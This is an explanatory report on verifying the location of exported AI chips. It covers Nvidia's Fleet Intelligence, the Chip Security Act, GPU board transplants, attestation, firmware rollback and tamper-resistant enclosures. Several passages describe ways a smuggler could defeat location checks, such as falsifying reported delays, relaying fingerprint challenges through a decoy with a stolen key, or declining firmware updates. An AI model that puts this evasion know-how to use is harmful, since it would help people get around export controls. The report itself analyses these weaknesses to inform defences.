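Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, made it generally available in May 2026, and offers it free to companies that own, operate or rent data-centre processors. Customers install a program on their servers that collects data on use, temperature, power and faults and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. According to Exame, Reuters reported in December 2025 that the location feature could estimate which country a processor was in from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

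The program can read data from the processors but can't change how they work. Nvidia also says that its processors have no remote off switch and no built-in tracker. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software uses attestation, a proof of the chip's identity, on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software also works with older Hopper chips such as the H100, but apparently without attestation.

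Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid, and those details determine how hard the location check would be to fool. If the program on the customer's server measures the delay and reports the result, a dishonest customer can change the program, whose source code is public, to report any delay. The delay reliably limits how far away the chip can be only if an outside server does the timing and the chip itself signs each timed reply.

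Until recently, customers could choose not to install the tracking software. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gives Nvidia some leverage over them. Enrolment was otherwise still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

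On 30 November, shortly before Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors so far and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. The company hasn't announced a timetable or any penalties.

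Epoch AI estimates that more than four times that number of chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The 100,000 processors are also probably the least suspicious, because most of their owners enrolled voluntarily. The new requirement should help with that, at least for neoclouds, but a shell company that says it is buying servers for its own use might not count as one.

A processor's location also does not show who is using it. Chips in a Malaysian data centre pass every test described here even if a Chinese company is renting them, which is why the November rule covers remote access separately.

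### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. Four House members from both parties introduced their own version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The Senate bill would require chips in export classes 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as periodic location checks through a server, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

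The bill leaves the choice of technology open. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, says companies could use periodic on-site audits instead of timed replies, so data centres with no internet connection could also comply. The companies, rather than the government, would have to show that the chips are where they should be.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. But neither chamber had voted on the final package by then, and the White House could still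 ask for changes.

Eastland describes the Act as directing the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Because of the "or", a company could comply without ever obtaining a signed and timed reply if the department accepts any inventory software. The CSET researchers found inventory software insufficiently secure, and Nvidia has described its own program as a tool for monitoring hardware health, integrity and inventory. The researchers recommend accepting only methods that meet all four of their conditions.

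Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that chip companies appear to dislike the proposal. It also reports that an industry group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the House bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia had told him privately that it could locate its AI chips (Βλαχάκης, *NVIDIA*, 2026). Foster has an interest in making tracking look easy, and his account of a private conversation is hard to check. But it fits Nvidia's later public decision to require foreign customers to install location software, which the company would hardly do if it thought the software couldn't work. However, nothing Nvidia has published suggests that it can find a chip whose owner has never installed the software.

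The feasibility objection is therefore much weaker now, at least for data-centre chips whose owners cooperate. It is harder to judge how much tracking would burden exporters. The timing itself would cost little if the IAPS estimate is roughly right, but exporters would also have to keep accurate records of who has each chip and employ staff to investigate every one that stops responding. CSIS also warns that foreign customers may trust American technology less if it reports on them.

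### Would the Act cover gaming cards?

The two export classes depend mainly on processing power, so some gaming cards fall into them. The RTX 4090 is over the limit of 4,800, and so is the RTX 5090, at 838 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

838 × 8 = about 6,700

Under the Senate bill's definition, exporters would have to track the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. The slower versions for China, the RTX 4090D and the RTX 5090D (which scores about 4,750), would be exempt. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed very little, but the final text could still exempt gaming cards.

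Tracking gaming cards would be difficult in any case. Fleet Intelligence is for data-centre processors, and the RTX 4090's generation isn't on its list. Gaming cards are also sold through shops, so the maker usually doesn't know who has them. Owners resell them and switch their computers off for weeks, so a month of silence is less suspicious from a gaming card than from a data-centre chip.

The workshops would be especially hard to catch this way. CT, the Shenzhen firm in the 2025 video, takes new RTX 5090s out of their retail boxes and can test them offline. A card might never respond to a landmark server before the workshop removes its processor, so there would be no earlier location to compare with a later one.

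## Which controls stop working when a chip moves to another board?

When a workshop rebuilds an RTX 4090, it moves the processor package and twelve memory chips to a new board and leaves everything else on the old card. Whether a control still works after the move therefore depends mainly on where the maker put it.

| Place of the control | Example | After the processor moves |
|---|---|---|
| Label or case | Serial number on a sticker | Stays with the old card |
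| Server management controller | Power limit for the whole server | Stays in the old server |
| Separate chip on the board | Location tracker, security chip with its own key | Stays on the old board, unless the processor refuses to run without it |
| Firmware storage | Power and memory settings | The workshop supplies new storage, and the die's signature check limits what can run |
| Driver | Limit on cryptocurrency mining | The move changes nothing, but the owner chooses the driver |
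| Die | Identity key, signature check, switched-off circuits | Travels with the processor and keeps working |

### Labels, controllers and trackers

A serial number on a sticker identifies the card as the factory sold it. After a rebuild, the number belongs to an empty board, so any inventory that relies on it will be wrong. Bloomberg could identify the Blackwell rack in the Shanghai loan filings because the borrower had listed the rack's serial number, but that number would not have helped anyone trace an individual processor that a workshop had moved elsewhere.

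The server management controller is a small computer on a server's main board that lets staff restart the machine, update its firmware and manage its power remotely. Operators can already use it to turn on or off the Nvidia H100's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. A government could ask for a controller that also limits or shuts down the accelerators, but an owner can avoid those limits by moving an H100 module to a server whose controller lacks these functions.

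The owner may not need to move the chip to defeat these controls. *SoK*, a review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, notes that management controllers have a poor security record and typically load firmware without checking that it is authentic.

The review also explains why engineers trust a board less than a chip. The features an attacker has to change on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those inside a chip, so a soldering iron and a microscope can be enough. Many designers therefore assume that an attacker can do anything to the board but nothing to the chip. Microsoft assumed this for the Xbox One, reasoning that an attack on the chip would cost more than several video games. The assumption is less safe for AI accelerators, which are worth far more than a few games.

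A key in a separate security chip stays behind with the rest of the board when the accelerator is moved. Nvidia puts such a chip on the switch trays that connect the accelerators in its large racks, where the key signs statements about the tray. If someone takes the accelerators out of the rack, the key can't show where they went.

### Could a processor refuse an unfamiliar board?

A maker could try to prevent this by pairing the processor with a tracker. Harrison and his coauthors describe how two chips can authenticate each other with secret keys, so that nobody can substitute an imitation without learning a key. If the processor required a signed reply from its own tracker at every start, it would be useless to a workshop that left the tracker behind.

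The workshop's obvious response would be to move the tracker too, a fourteenth part that is probably easier to solder than the processor. The tracker would then keep working on the new board, as the maker wants, but the workshop would control its surroundings. Cryptography doesn't protect simple electrical inputs, as Harrison and colleagues point out, so the workshop could feed the tracker fake satellite signals and make it sign false positions.

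Pairing also requires a change to the die. A maker willing to change the die could instead have it sign timed location requests itself, without a tracker. This would also simplify repairs, because a paired processor would need the maker's permission to accept a replacement for a broken tracker.

The gaming chips in the Shenzhen trade have no effective check of this kind. They run on boards that Nvidia didn't design or approve, and the 48 GB card in the Russian teardown worked with Nvidia's ordinary drivers. This is to be expected, since Nvidia supplies its gaming processors to many card makers that design their own boards.

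### What moves with the die

Nvidia burns a private identity key into each H100's fuses, tiny elements on the die that the factory can set only once. It also issues each chip a certificate that a verifier can check and Nvidia can revoke. None of this depends on the board, so an H100 moved to a Chinese board should still sign messages under the same identity. A transplant alone would not help a smuggler pass a timed location check, because the landmark server would still be exchanging messages with the same die.

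Performance limits can also be built into the die. The RTX 4090D, for example, has fewer processing blocks switched on than the RTX 4090. Workshops double its memory, but Chinese rental companies and resellers still advertise the modified card as a 4090D. If workshops could turn on the disabled blocks, they would presumably do so and charge more. This is only modest evidence that the limit is hard to remove, because some of those blocks may be defective, but it fits the pattern of workshops changing parts around the die and not the die itself.

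Attestation can sometimes reveal changes to the package too. Nvidia warns that a permitted repair, which permanently switches off faulty channels to an H100-generation chip's high-bandwidth memory, changes the measurements the chip reports. Older drivers don't recognise the new values, so attestation fails. A workshop that changed an accelerator's memory might cause a similar mismatch. Since permitted repairs can also make attestation fail, a failure justifies a closer look but doesn't prove tampering.

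A chip also has a physical fingerprint, made up of small manufacturing differences that software can measure. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed how long each of an RTX 5090's 170 processing blocks took to reach data in the cache on the die. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and its correlation with the first measurement stayed at or above 0.9997. Their software also told the card apart from an RTX Pro 6000 every time. But the Pro 6000 is a different product with 188 blocks, so this was easier than telling two RTX 5090s apart.

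Tee and Happel ran that harder comparison with 24 H200s. They identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one measurement, and every time when they took the better of two measurements. These fingerprints come from the die, so they would probably survive a move to another board, but neither pair of researchers tested that. Tee and Happel say that stability after transport still needs study.

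To stop an owner from replaying a recorded fingerprint, Tee and Happel have the server choose a new random input for each measurement. Their test takes about 2.9 seconds, however, and location checks depend on milliseconds:

1 percent of 2.9 seconds = 29 milliseconds

29 milliseconds × 100 km per millisecond = 2,900 km

An owner who could run the test 1 percent faster than expected could make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. The maker would also have to record every chip's fingerprints before selling it.

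### Do gaming cards support attestation?

The H100's identity key is useful only because the chip can sign statements with it for an outsider, which is called attestation. Nvidia appears not to offer this on its GeForce gaming cards. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, a hardware list for confidential computing, includes the H100, H200, B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, but no GeForce card. In a 2024 thread on Nvidia's forum, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a developer asked which processors other than the H100 supported attestation. The reply was "effectively just Hopper", the generation of the H100 and H200.

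Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which explains the results of an attestation check, describes a test of whether the chip belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation. The RTX 4090 belongs to neither. Its generation is Ada Lovelace, which came between Ampere and Blackwell in the gaming line.

The documents are less clear about the RTX 5090. Nvidia's Corelib software library collects attestation evidence without confidential computing. Nvidia lists the Blackwell generation, which includes the RTX 5090, as supported, but doesn't list individual products. It has also brought confidential computing to the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, which has the same die as the RTX 5090. The gaming card therefore probably contains the necessary circuits, even if Nvidia has switched them off or never issued certificates for them. Alpay and Alpay developed their fingerprint partly because they consider Nvidia's attestation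 unavailable to someone renting a consumer Blackwell card.

Nvidia has not stated outright in these documents that GeForce cards can't perform attestation, but attestation is not a safe assumption for the cards that workshops are rebuilding now. If the Chip Security Act covers the RTX 5090, Nvidia would have to enable attestation on future cards or track them another way.

### Why firmware and drivers are the weak middle

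A workshop controls the firmware storage on its new board, so the chip maker has to rely on the signature check inside the die. Nvidia has authenticated the firmware of its data-centre processors since the V100, and later generations added encryption and a way to revoke old versions. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says the current hardware also blocks any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

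A firmware restriction works against a hostile owner only if the die rejects any firmware the maker hasn't signed. Even a perfect signature check won't stop the owner if the maker has ever signed a version that permits what the owner wants, because that version will pass.

Tom's Hardware reports that rebuilt 48 GB RTX 4090s run on altered firmware. Nvidia never sold a 48 GB version, so its firmware protection evidently didn't limit the card to the memory Nvidia intended. The firmware controls failed on one gaming card, and nobody had to obtain an identity key. This doesn't show that the newer protections on an H100 would fail in the same way.

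Older firmware is a serious problem for any location check that arrives as an update. Every H100 now in use left the factory with genuine firmware that doesn't enforce such a check. A smuggler can decline the update, and a die that has never received it will still accept the older version.

Makers can stop owners from returning to older firmware after an update. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, servers that use confidential computing with version 1.8.0 or later of the Hopper server firmware have no supported way to return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This works only on machines whose owners have installed the newer version. For chips not yet sold, a maker could set the minimum version at the factory, which is a good reason to build in a control before export instead of adding it afterwards.

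Game consoles show that these checks are hard to get right, but that it can be done. The original Xbox sent a secret key across its board unencrypted because Microsoft thought the connection was too fast for amateurs to read, but hackers read it. The Xbox 360 had much better protection and used fuses to stop owners from returning to old software, but mistakes in the checks let hackers return to it anyway. Microsoft corrected those mistakes, and Harrison and his coauthors found no board attack that works on the console's last revision. That took two generations of consoles, and each revision protected only machines Microsoft had not yet sold.

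Driver controls are weaker still, because a driver is a program on the owner's computer, and the owner can keep an old one, install a different one or try to modify it. Attestation gives an outsider some chance of noticing. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence compares a chip's signed measurements with the expected values, either daily or on request, and reports a pass or a fail. The chip keeps running after a failed check unless someone acts on the report.

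### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Chipmakers have commercial reasons to want controls like these. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a company could use them to keep gaming chips out of AI data centres. Nvidia tried something similar with cryptocurrency in early 2021, when miners were buying so many gaming cards that players could hardly find one. It designed the RTX 3060 to detect the mining of Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards, and run it at about half speed.

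Nvidia first claimed that its mining limiter could not be hacked, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. It then told PC Gamer, more narrowly, that "end users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver", because the driver, silicon and firmware all took part in a secure handshake. Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not get around the limit, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.

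AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* was sceptical of the hash rate limit from the start. It warned that miners needed only one driver without the limit, which they could then use on every RTX 3060.

The limit lasted less than three weeks after the card went on sale on 25 February. Bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported that by mid-March miners could run the card at full speed with a development driver released by Nvidia. The handshake included the die, but it didn't stop the miners because Nvidia's own driver allowed full-speed mining.

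Nvidia's fix applied only to new cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* explains that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May would not work with the older drivers. Miners who already had a card could keep using the driver that bypassed the throttle.

Nvidia put the limiter on other cards in the same series, including every RTX 3080 Ti. Mining programs could already get around it by October 2022, when Nvidia removed it in a new driver without mentioning this in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a closely related currency for its article *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*. The new driver raised the card's speed by 37 percent, from 75 million to 103 million calculations a second.

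By then the limiter had little mining left to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* reports that Ethereum had stopped using mining, and PC Gamer found that mining was far from profitable even at the higher speed. TechPowerUp thought Nvidia removed the limit to help clear its unsold stock.

The limiter ran entirely on the miner's own computer, so nobody outside could tell that a card was using the wrong driver. With a location check, a landmark server could detect that a chip had stopped replying or was running old firmware, provided someone had registered the chip before it disappeared. The server could then alert officials, but it couldn't make the chip install anything.

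### What the transplants prove

Ordinary workshops have moved gaming chips to new boards, which removes any control that exists only on the old board. They could very likely do the same with accelerators. A tracker would therefore be a poor choice for either kind of chip if the processor can run without it.

Rebuilt RTX 4090s are not evidence that anyone has copied or otherwise defeated a key inside a die. The workshop moves the chip package without opening it, and the card runs games and AI models whether or not its key is intact. Apparently no one has ever required these cards to prove their identity, so their makers had no reason to attack a key.

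The fact that no workshop has shown such an attack is also little reassurance. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that makers of commercial chips don't usually design security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. Board work can also be a first step in an attack on the die. Harrison and his coauthors describe attackers who move a chip to a board built for measuring it. The Shenzhen workshops already have the skill for that step, but not the laboratory equipment for the rest of the attack.

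## How well do protections inside a chip resist someone who holds it?

Chip makers mostly design security features to protect an owner's data from other people. A chip that reports its own location has to resist tampering by its owner. O'Gara and colleagues call this a different threat model because the attacker physically has the chip.

Someone who holds the chip can work on it for as long as it stays useful, which O'Gara and colleagues assume is around three years for an AI accelerator. The attacker controls the power supply, temperature and network connection, and can repeat an experiment as often as he likes. He can also afford to ruin chips while he learns. Twenty accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $600,000, but broken ones should be much cheaper and may be just as good for practice. The two Shenzhen repair firms that spoke to Reuters say they can handle 700 chips a month between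 them.

Even so, a successful attack can be slow and expensive. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Physical Tamper Resistance* describes a firm that spent half a million dollars trying and failing to work out how a games console recognised approved memory modules. Someone eventually managed it with a custom laboratory and a seven-figure budget. Anyone who solved that problem could sell as many compatible modules as they liked. Identity keys are less rewarding to attack because every chip has a different one.

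### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts the likely attackers into three tiers:

| Tier | Who they are | What they can realistically do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting | Exploit weak firmware checks and faulty licence logic, or disguise what a chip is computing |
| 2 | Well-funded private groups in countries that tolerate them | Measure or disturb selected chips with equipment that is on general sale |
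| 3 | States with semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories | Read or alter circuits inside individual chips, or plant a weakness during design or manufacture |

Ansari thinks makers can deal with the first tier using methods they already have, such as signed firmware. The second tier is harder because defences against measurement take up space and power. One published design for small security circuits allows about 40,000 transistors per circuit, which Ansari considers tight, judging by what such defences need in bank cards and payment terminals.

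Ansari expects that a state could open one chip but not thousands, because attacking them one at a time would not be worth the cost, even for a state. The more serious danger from states is therefore a weakness planted in the supply chain, which would be in every chip of a production run.

The argument about thousands of chips is plausible, but Ansari gives no cost per chip to support it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, believe that states can probably defeat the best protective enclosures available, but say the cost for each additional device is difficult to estimate. That cost matters a great deal at scale, because 10,000 chips would take one specialist about 190 years at a week per chip, but would take a machine only 14 months at an hour per chip. The laboratory equipment is getting cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues, although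 the chips are getting more complicated, which makes the right circuit harder to find.

The Shenzhen workshops share features of the first two tiers. They are run for profit, as in the first tier, but most of their skill is with hardware rather than firmware. They work in a country where selling diverted chips is legal, as in the second tier. No workshop has shown that it can measure a secret inside a working chip, so on the evidence so far they belong at the top of the first tier. They could buy second-tier equipment if they had a reason to, but they would also need people who know how to use it.

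Designers of chip protections sometimes plan for a much stronger opponent than a repair firm. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) treats a secret private project with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise as its main threat. At 500 chips a month and no more than $2,800 each, the larger of the two repair firms would take in at most $16.8 million a year, and would need about 60 years to take in $1 billion.

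Attackers also differ in whether they have to hide their tampering. A data-centre company in Malaysia that wants to buy more chips next year has to keep any tampering with the last delivery secret, while a workshop in Shenzhen doesn't. Ansari recommends tamper-evident protection, modelled on nuclear inspections. An attack might still succeed, but it would leave traces that an inspector could find. This could work well in Malaysia but would do little about a chip in Shenzhen, which no US inspector is likely to see.

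### What a stolen identity key is worth

If someone copied a chip's identity key, a decoy could answer the landmark server while the chip worked somewhere else. O'Gara and colleagues therefore conclude that location checks will succeed only if owners can't read the keys.

A key takes up very little memory, so one cheap computer in Singapore could hold the keys of a thousand accelerators and answer for all of them. Almost all the cost of the deception would come from extracting the keys from the chips.

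The smuggler needs a separate key for each chip he wants to hide if the landmark server checks which chip signed each reply. If the server accepted a reply from any genuine Nvidia chip, a single stolen key would be enough to hide them all. A register that ties each chip to its own public key is therefore as important as protecting the private key inside the chip.

The smuggler also has to read the key without destroying the chip, because the key authenticates only the chip it came from. He can ruin any number of chips while developing a method, but the finished method has to leave each accelerator usable. This makes location fraud harder than some other uses of a stolen key. For instance, someone faking a secure cloud server may be able to use the key from a machine that no longer works.

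A maker that learns a key has been stolen can revoke its certificate, but it has little sign of a careful theft because the key appears in only one place. An inspector has a better chance of detecting it, since he would find one small computer where there should be a thousand accelerators.

### The published attacks of 2025

In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from machines with current Intel or AMD processors. It requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks Nvidia's attestation, which relies on those processors when protecting a customer's work in the cloud.

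AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no fix. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel takes the same position and that there is no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside research.

The stolen keys belonged to the server's main processor, not the Nvidia chip. A location check would be exposed to this attack if the server signed replies for its accelerators. If each accelerator signed its own replies, the attacker would still have to extract a key from the accelerator's die, which TEE.fail doesn't do. The attack costs less than $1,000, which any of the workshops could afford, so a location check should not depend on the server.

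Tee and Happel write that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. The research they cite on extracting keys with laboratory equipment concerns other kinds of chips, so it shows that the danger is realistic, but not that anyone has extracted a key from an H100.

Makers sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access. AMD began releasing firmware updates for it in December 2025, but a smuggler can choose not to install them.

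### Keys made from manufacturing variation

One defence is to compute the key each time the chip needs it instead of storing it. The chip derives the key from small manufacturing differences in its own circuits, which it measures with a circuit called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. When the chip is off, the key doesn't exist anywhere, so an attacker can't read it by scanning the silicon.

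The key still has to exist while the chip is using it, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with the right equipment might read it then. Some PUFs can produce many different keys, so that no single one appears often. This doesn't help with stored data, since the chip needs the same key each time it decrypts the data. It might work better for location checks if the maker registered enough public keys for each chip to use a new one every few replies.

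The usual kind of PUF sits inside the die, so cooling and fast links are no obstacle to using it. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that it protects only the key. An attacker who can't read the key might still interfere with the circuit that controls when the key is used.

A maker can add a PUF only when it designs a new chip. No update can replace the key already fused into an H100.

### Recognising a chip without a key

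Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with hardware fingerprints. To produce a fingerprint, the chip's processing blocks race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. A seed, or starting number, from the server determines which parts of each block take part and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different pattern, so the maker needs a separate record for every seed the server will use.

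The researchers tested 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace, running two seeds ten times on each chip, for a total of 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the maker's records and the other two as later checks. The paper's "up to 100%" accuracy comes from using the better match of two checks.

The sample is small for such a high figure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the paired checks goes down to 98.5 percent, which would mean 15 errors in 1,000. The number of different pairs of chips was also limited:

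24 × 23 ÷ 2 = 276 pairs

If one pair in a thousand were too similar to tell apart, this test would probably have missed it. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips, which has about five billion pairs, would contain about five million such pairs. A location check is easier than the test in one respect, because the server only has to check whether the pattern fits the chip that should be answering.

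Registration could take a lot of factory time. Suppose that the server checks each chip once a day for five years, never repeats a seed, and needs eight recorded runs for each seed, as in the experiment:

1,825 seeds × 8 runs × 2.9 seconds = 42,340 seconds, or nearly 12 hours per chip

Weekly checks would cut this to about 1.7 hours. A manufacturer might accept that for a $30,000 accelerator, but hardly for a gaming card.

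If fingerprinting works, a smuggler with a copied key and a cheap computer would also have to predict the chip's answers with software. Tee and Happel accept that they have not shown this to be impossible. They suggest developing many different tests, so that someone who has defeated all the known ones still has to worry about the next. However, the maker would have to record every chip's answers to those secret tests before sale, so it couldn't invent new tests for chips it had already sold.

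Timing is a more serious problem. Using the identity key for a fast reply and the fingerprint for a slower check of who is answering would not get around the test's slowness. A decoy in Singapore with a stolen key could sign the fast reply itself, forward the seed to the real chip in Shenzhen, and return the correct fingerprint about three seconds later. The extra journey would add only about 26 milliseconds, which is easy to hide in a test of that length. The method needs a much faster test, or one whose running time hardly varies and which nobody can speed up.

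Some fingerprints identify only a chip's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes one based on small rounding errors, which are the same on all devices of one model but differ between models. This could show that an accelerator responded rather than another kind of processor, but not which accelerator, so a smuggler could leave one behind to respond for hundreds.

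Fingerprinting needs no new circuits, special packaging or cooling changes, so it could start on existing chips whose owners cooperate. Ideally, an inspector would be in the room while the server records the patterns. Fingerprinting can't help with a chip that someone has already diverted, because the server has no earlier pattern to compare against and the owner has no reason to run the test.

### Enclosures that erase their secrets

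Banks have used tamper-resistant enclosures for cryptographic keys since the 1980s. In early models, opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. Later models surround the electronics with a layer of sensors that detect cutting or drilling. *Physical Tamper Resistance* discusses IBM's 4758, the first commercial processor to reach the highest US government grade for physical protection. Anderson and his students attacked it between 2000 and 2005. They found no way through the enclosure, but they did find sequences of ordinary commands that made the processor reveal keys and bank PINs. A strong enclosure can still contain faulty software, and an AI accelerator runs far more software than a bank module.

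Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top grade in 2025, from IBM and a firm called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although someone has broken an older IBM model. It isn't clear how well they would resist an attack by a state.

An enclosure that erases the identity key when opened stops an attacker from reaching the key that way. A smuggler can still move the sealed unit, and he can still use the chip after the key is erased unless the designers make the chip unable to run without it. The main benefit for location checks is that he can't leave a convincing decoy behind. The landmark server stops getting valid replies, so officials at least know that the chip is missing.

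Some enclosures combine this approach with a PUF by computing the key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall. Damage to the wall changes the measurement, so the chip can no longer produce the right key. This works without a battery, which is useful for a chip that may spend months in a warehouse. But the measurement can take several seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, so the enclosure also needs faster sensors while the chip is running.

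#### Heat, cables and repairs

An accelerator is much harder to enclose than a bank module because it has to get rid of up to 1,200 watts of heat. Designers can put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, but then the layer has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Or they can put the cooler inside the protective layer, but then air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, with radio sensors to detect any change in the foam's shape.

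Fast links also have to cross the enclosure wall, and any unencrypted data they carry is exposed to an attacker with access to the cable. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its NVLink traffic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer Nvidia systems that encrypt the links between several Blackwell processors. This makes it more practical to enclose each chip separately, but only from Blackwell onwards.

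The alternative is a larger enclosure around a whole server or rack, which keeps the fastest links inside. It is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit tightly around one type of chip. The drawback is that all the chips inside share one wall. A rack with 72 Blackwell chips at 1,200 watts each gives off more than 86 kilowatts, and it is also likely to need repairs. If each chip has a 2 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one of the 72 fails is:

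1 − 0.98^72 = 77 percent

When chips break, operators would have to open the enclosure, which is meant to stay sealed, or use spare chips installed beforehand and leave the broken ones inside.

Failures are common in large clusters. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or more than eight a day. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. Sealed units would make repairs slower, and the Shenzhen repair firms would have to break into the enclosure before they could fix a board.

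False alarms are another risk. *Physical Tamper Resistance* reports that some security modules erase themselves at about −20°C, although aircraft holds often reach −40°C. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. If each AI chip had one false alarm in a hundred years, a company with 100,000 chips would have about three a day. That may be tolerable if the maker can restore the key, but if every alarm left a $30,000 chip useless, the company would lose about $30 million a year.

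*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and fast links among the unsolved problems, and finds little evidence of how well tamper-proofing works in practice. Petrie and Aarne think a simpler, tamper-evident enclosure would take one to three years and two to ten person-years of work. They would borrow methods from nuclear monitoring, such as seals and constant video. The enclosure could go on existing servers, but only in data centres that let someone install it and return to inspect it.

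#### Could this stop the card workshops?

O'Gara and colleagues cite the rebuilding of gaming cards as a misuse that tamper protection could prevent. One of their ideas is to embed components in a material that is hard to work with, which would make modifying devices on an industrial scale more expensive. If workers damaged even a quarter of the processors when removing them, many rebuilds would stop being profitable at current card prices.

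This would be much simpler than an enclosure with sensors, but it would also make honest repairs harder. Every company that builds cards around Nvidia's gaming processors would have to use the material. It would have no effect on loose processors that reach the workshops before being soldered to a board.

### A second processor to check the first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining an enclosure with a small additional computer, called a "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside, with access to all data and instructions that pass. It would sign statements about the chip's location or its work. Opening the enclosure would erase the signing key and, if the designers chose, permanently disable the chip.

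Unlike a location test, the guarantee processor could limit how many chips work together, or prove that training a model took less than a given amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. That could help when a Malaysian data centre rents its chips to a Chinese company, since the chips would pass a location check. The design would be open source so that rival governments could check it for hidden controls.

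Speed is the main difficulty. If all data has to pass through the guarantee processor, the processor must keep up with the fastest links on the chip. Petrie and Aarne favour building it into the network card, which handles about 100 gigabytes a second in current designs. This may be possible without the chip maker's full cooperation. But network cards carry traffic between racks, while the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's large racks exchange data over NVLink. The guarantee processor would have to monitor work inside the rack indirectly, for instance by reading samples from the chips' memory, and an attacker might be able to falsify what it reads. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has yet measured how much it would slow the chip down.

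The proposal aims to withstand attacks by states. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that early versions "may need to compromise on security". Two of them also think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, so early versions would more realistically protect against smugglers and workshops than against a government laboratory.

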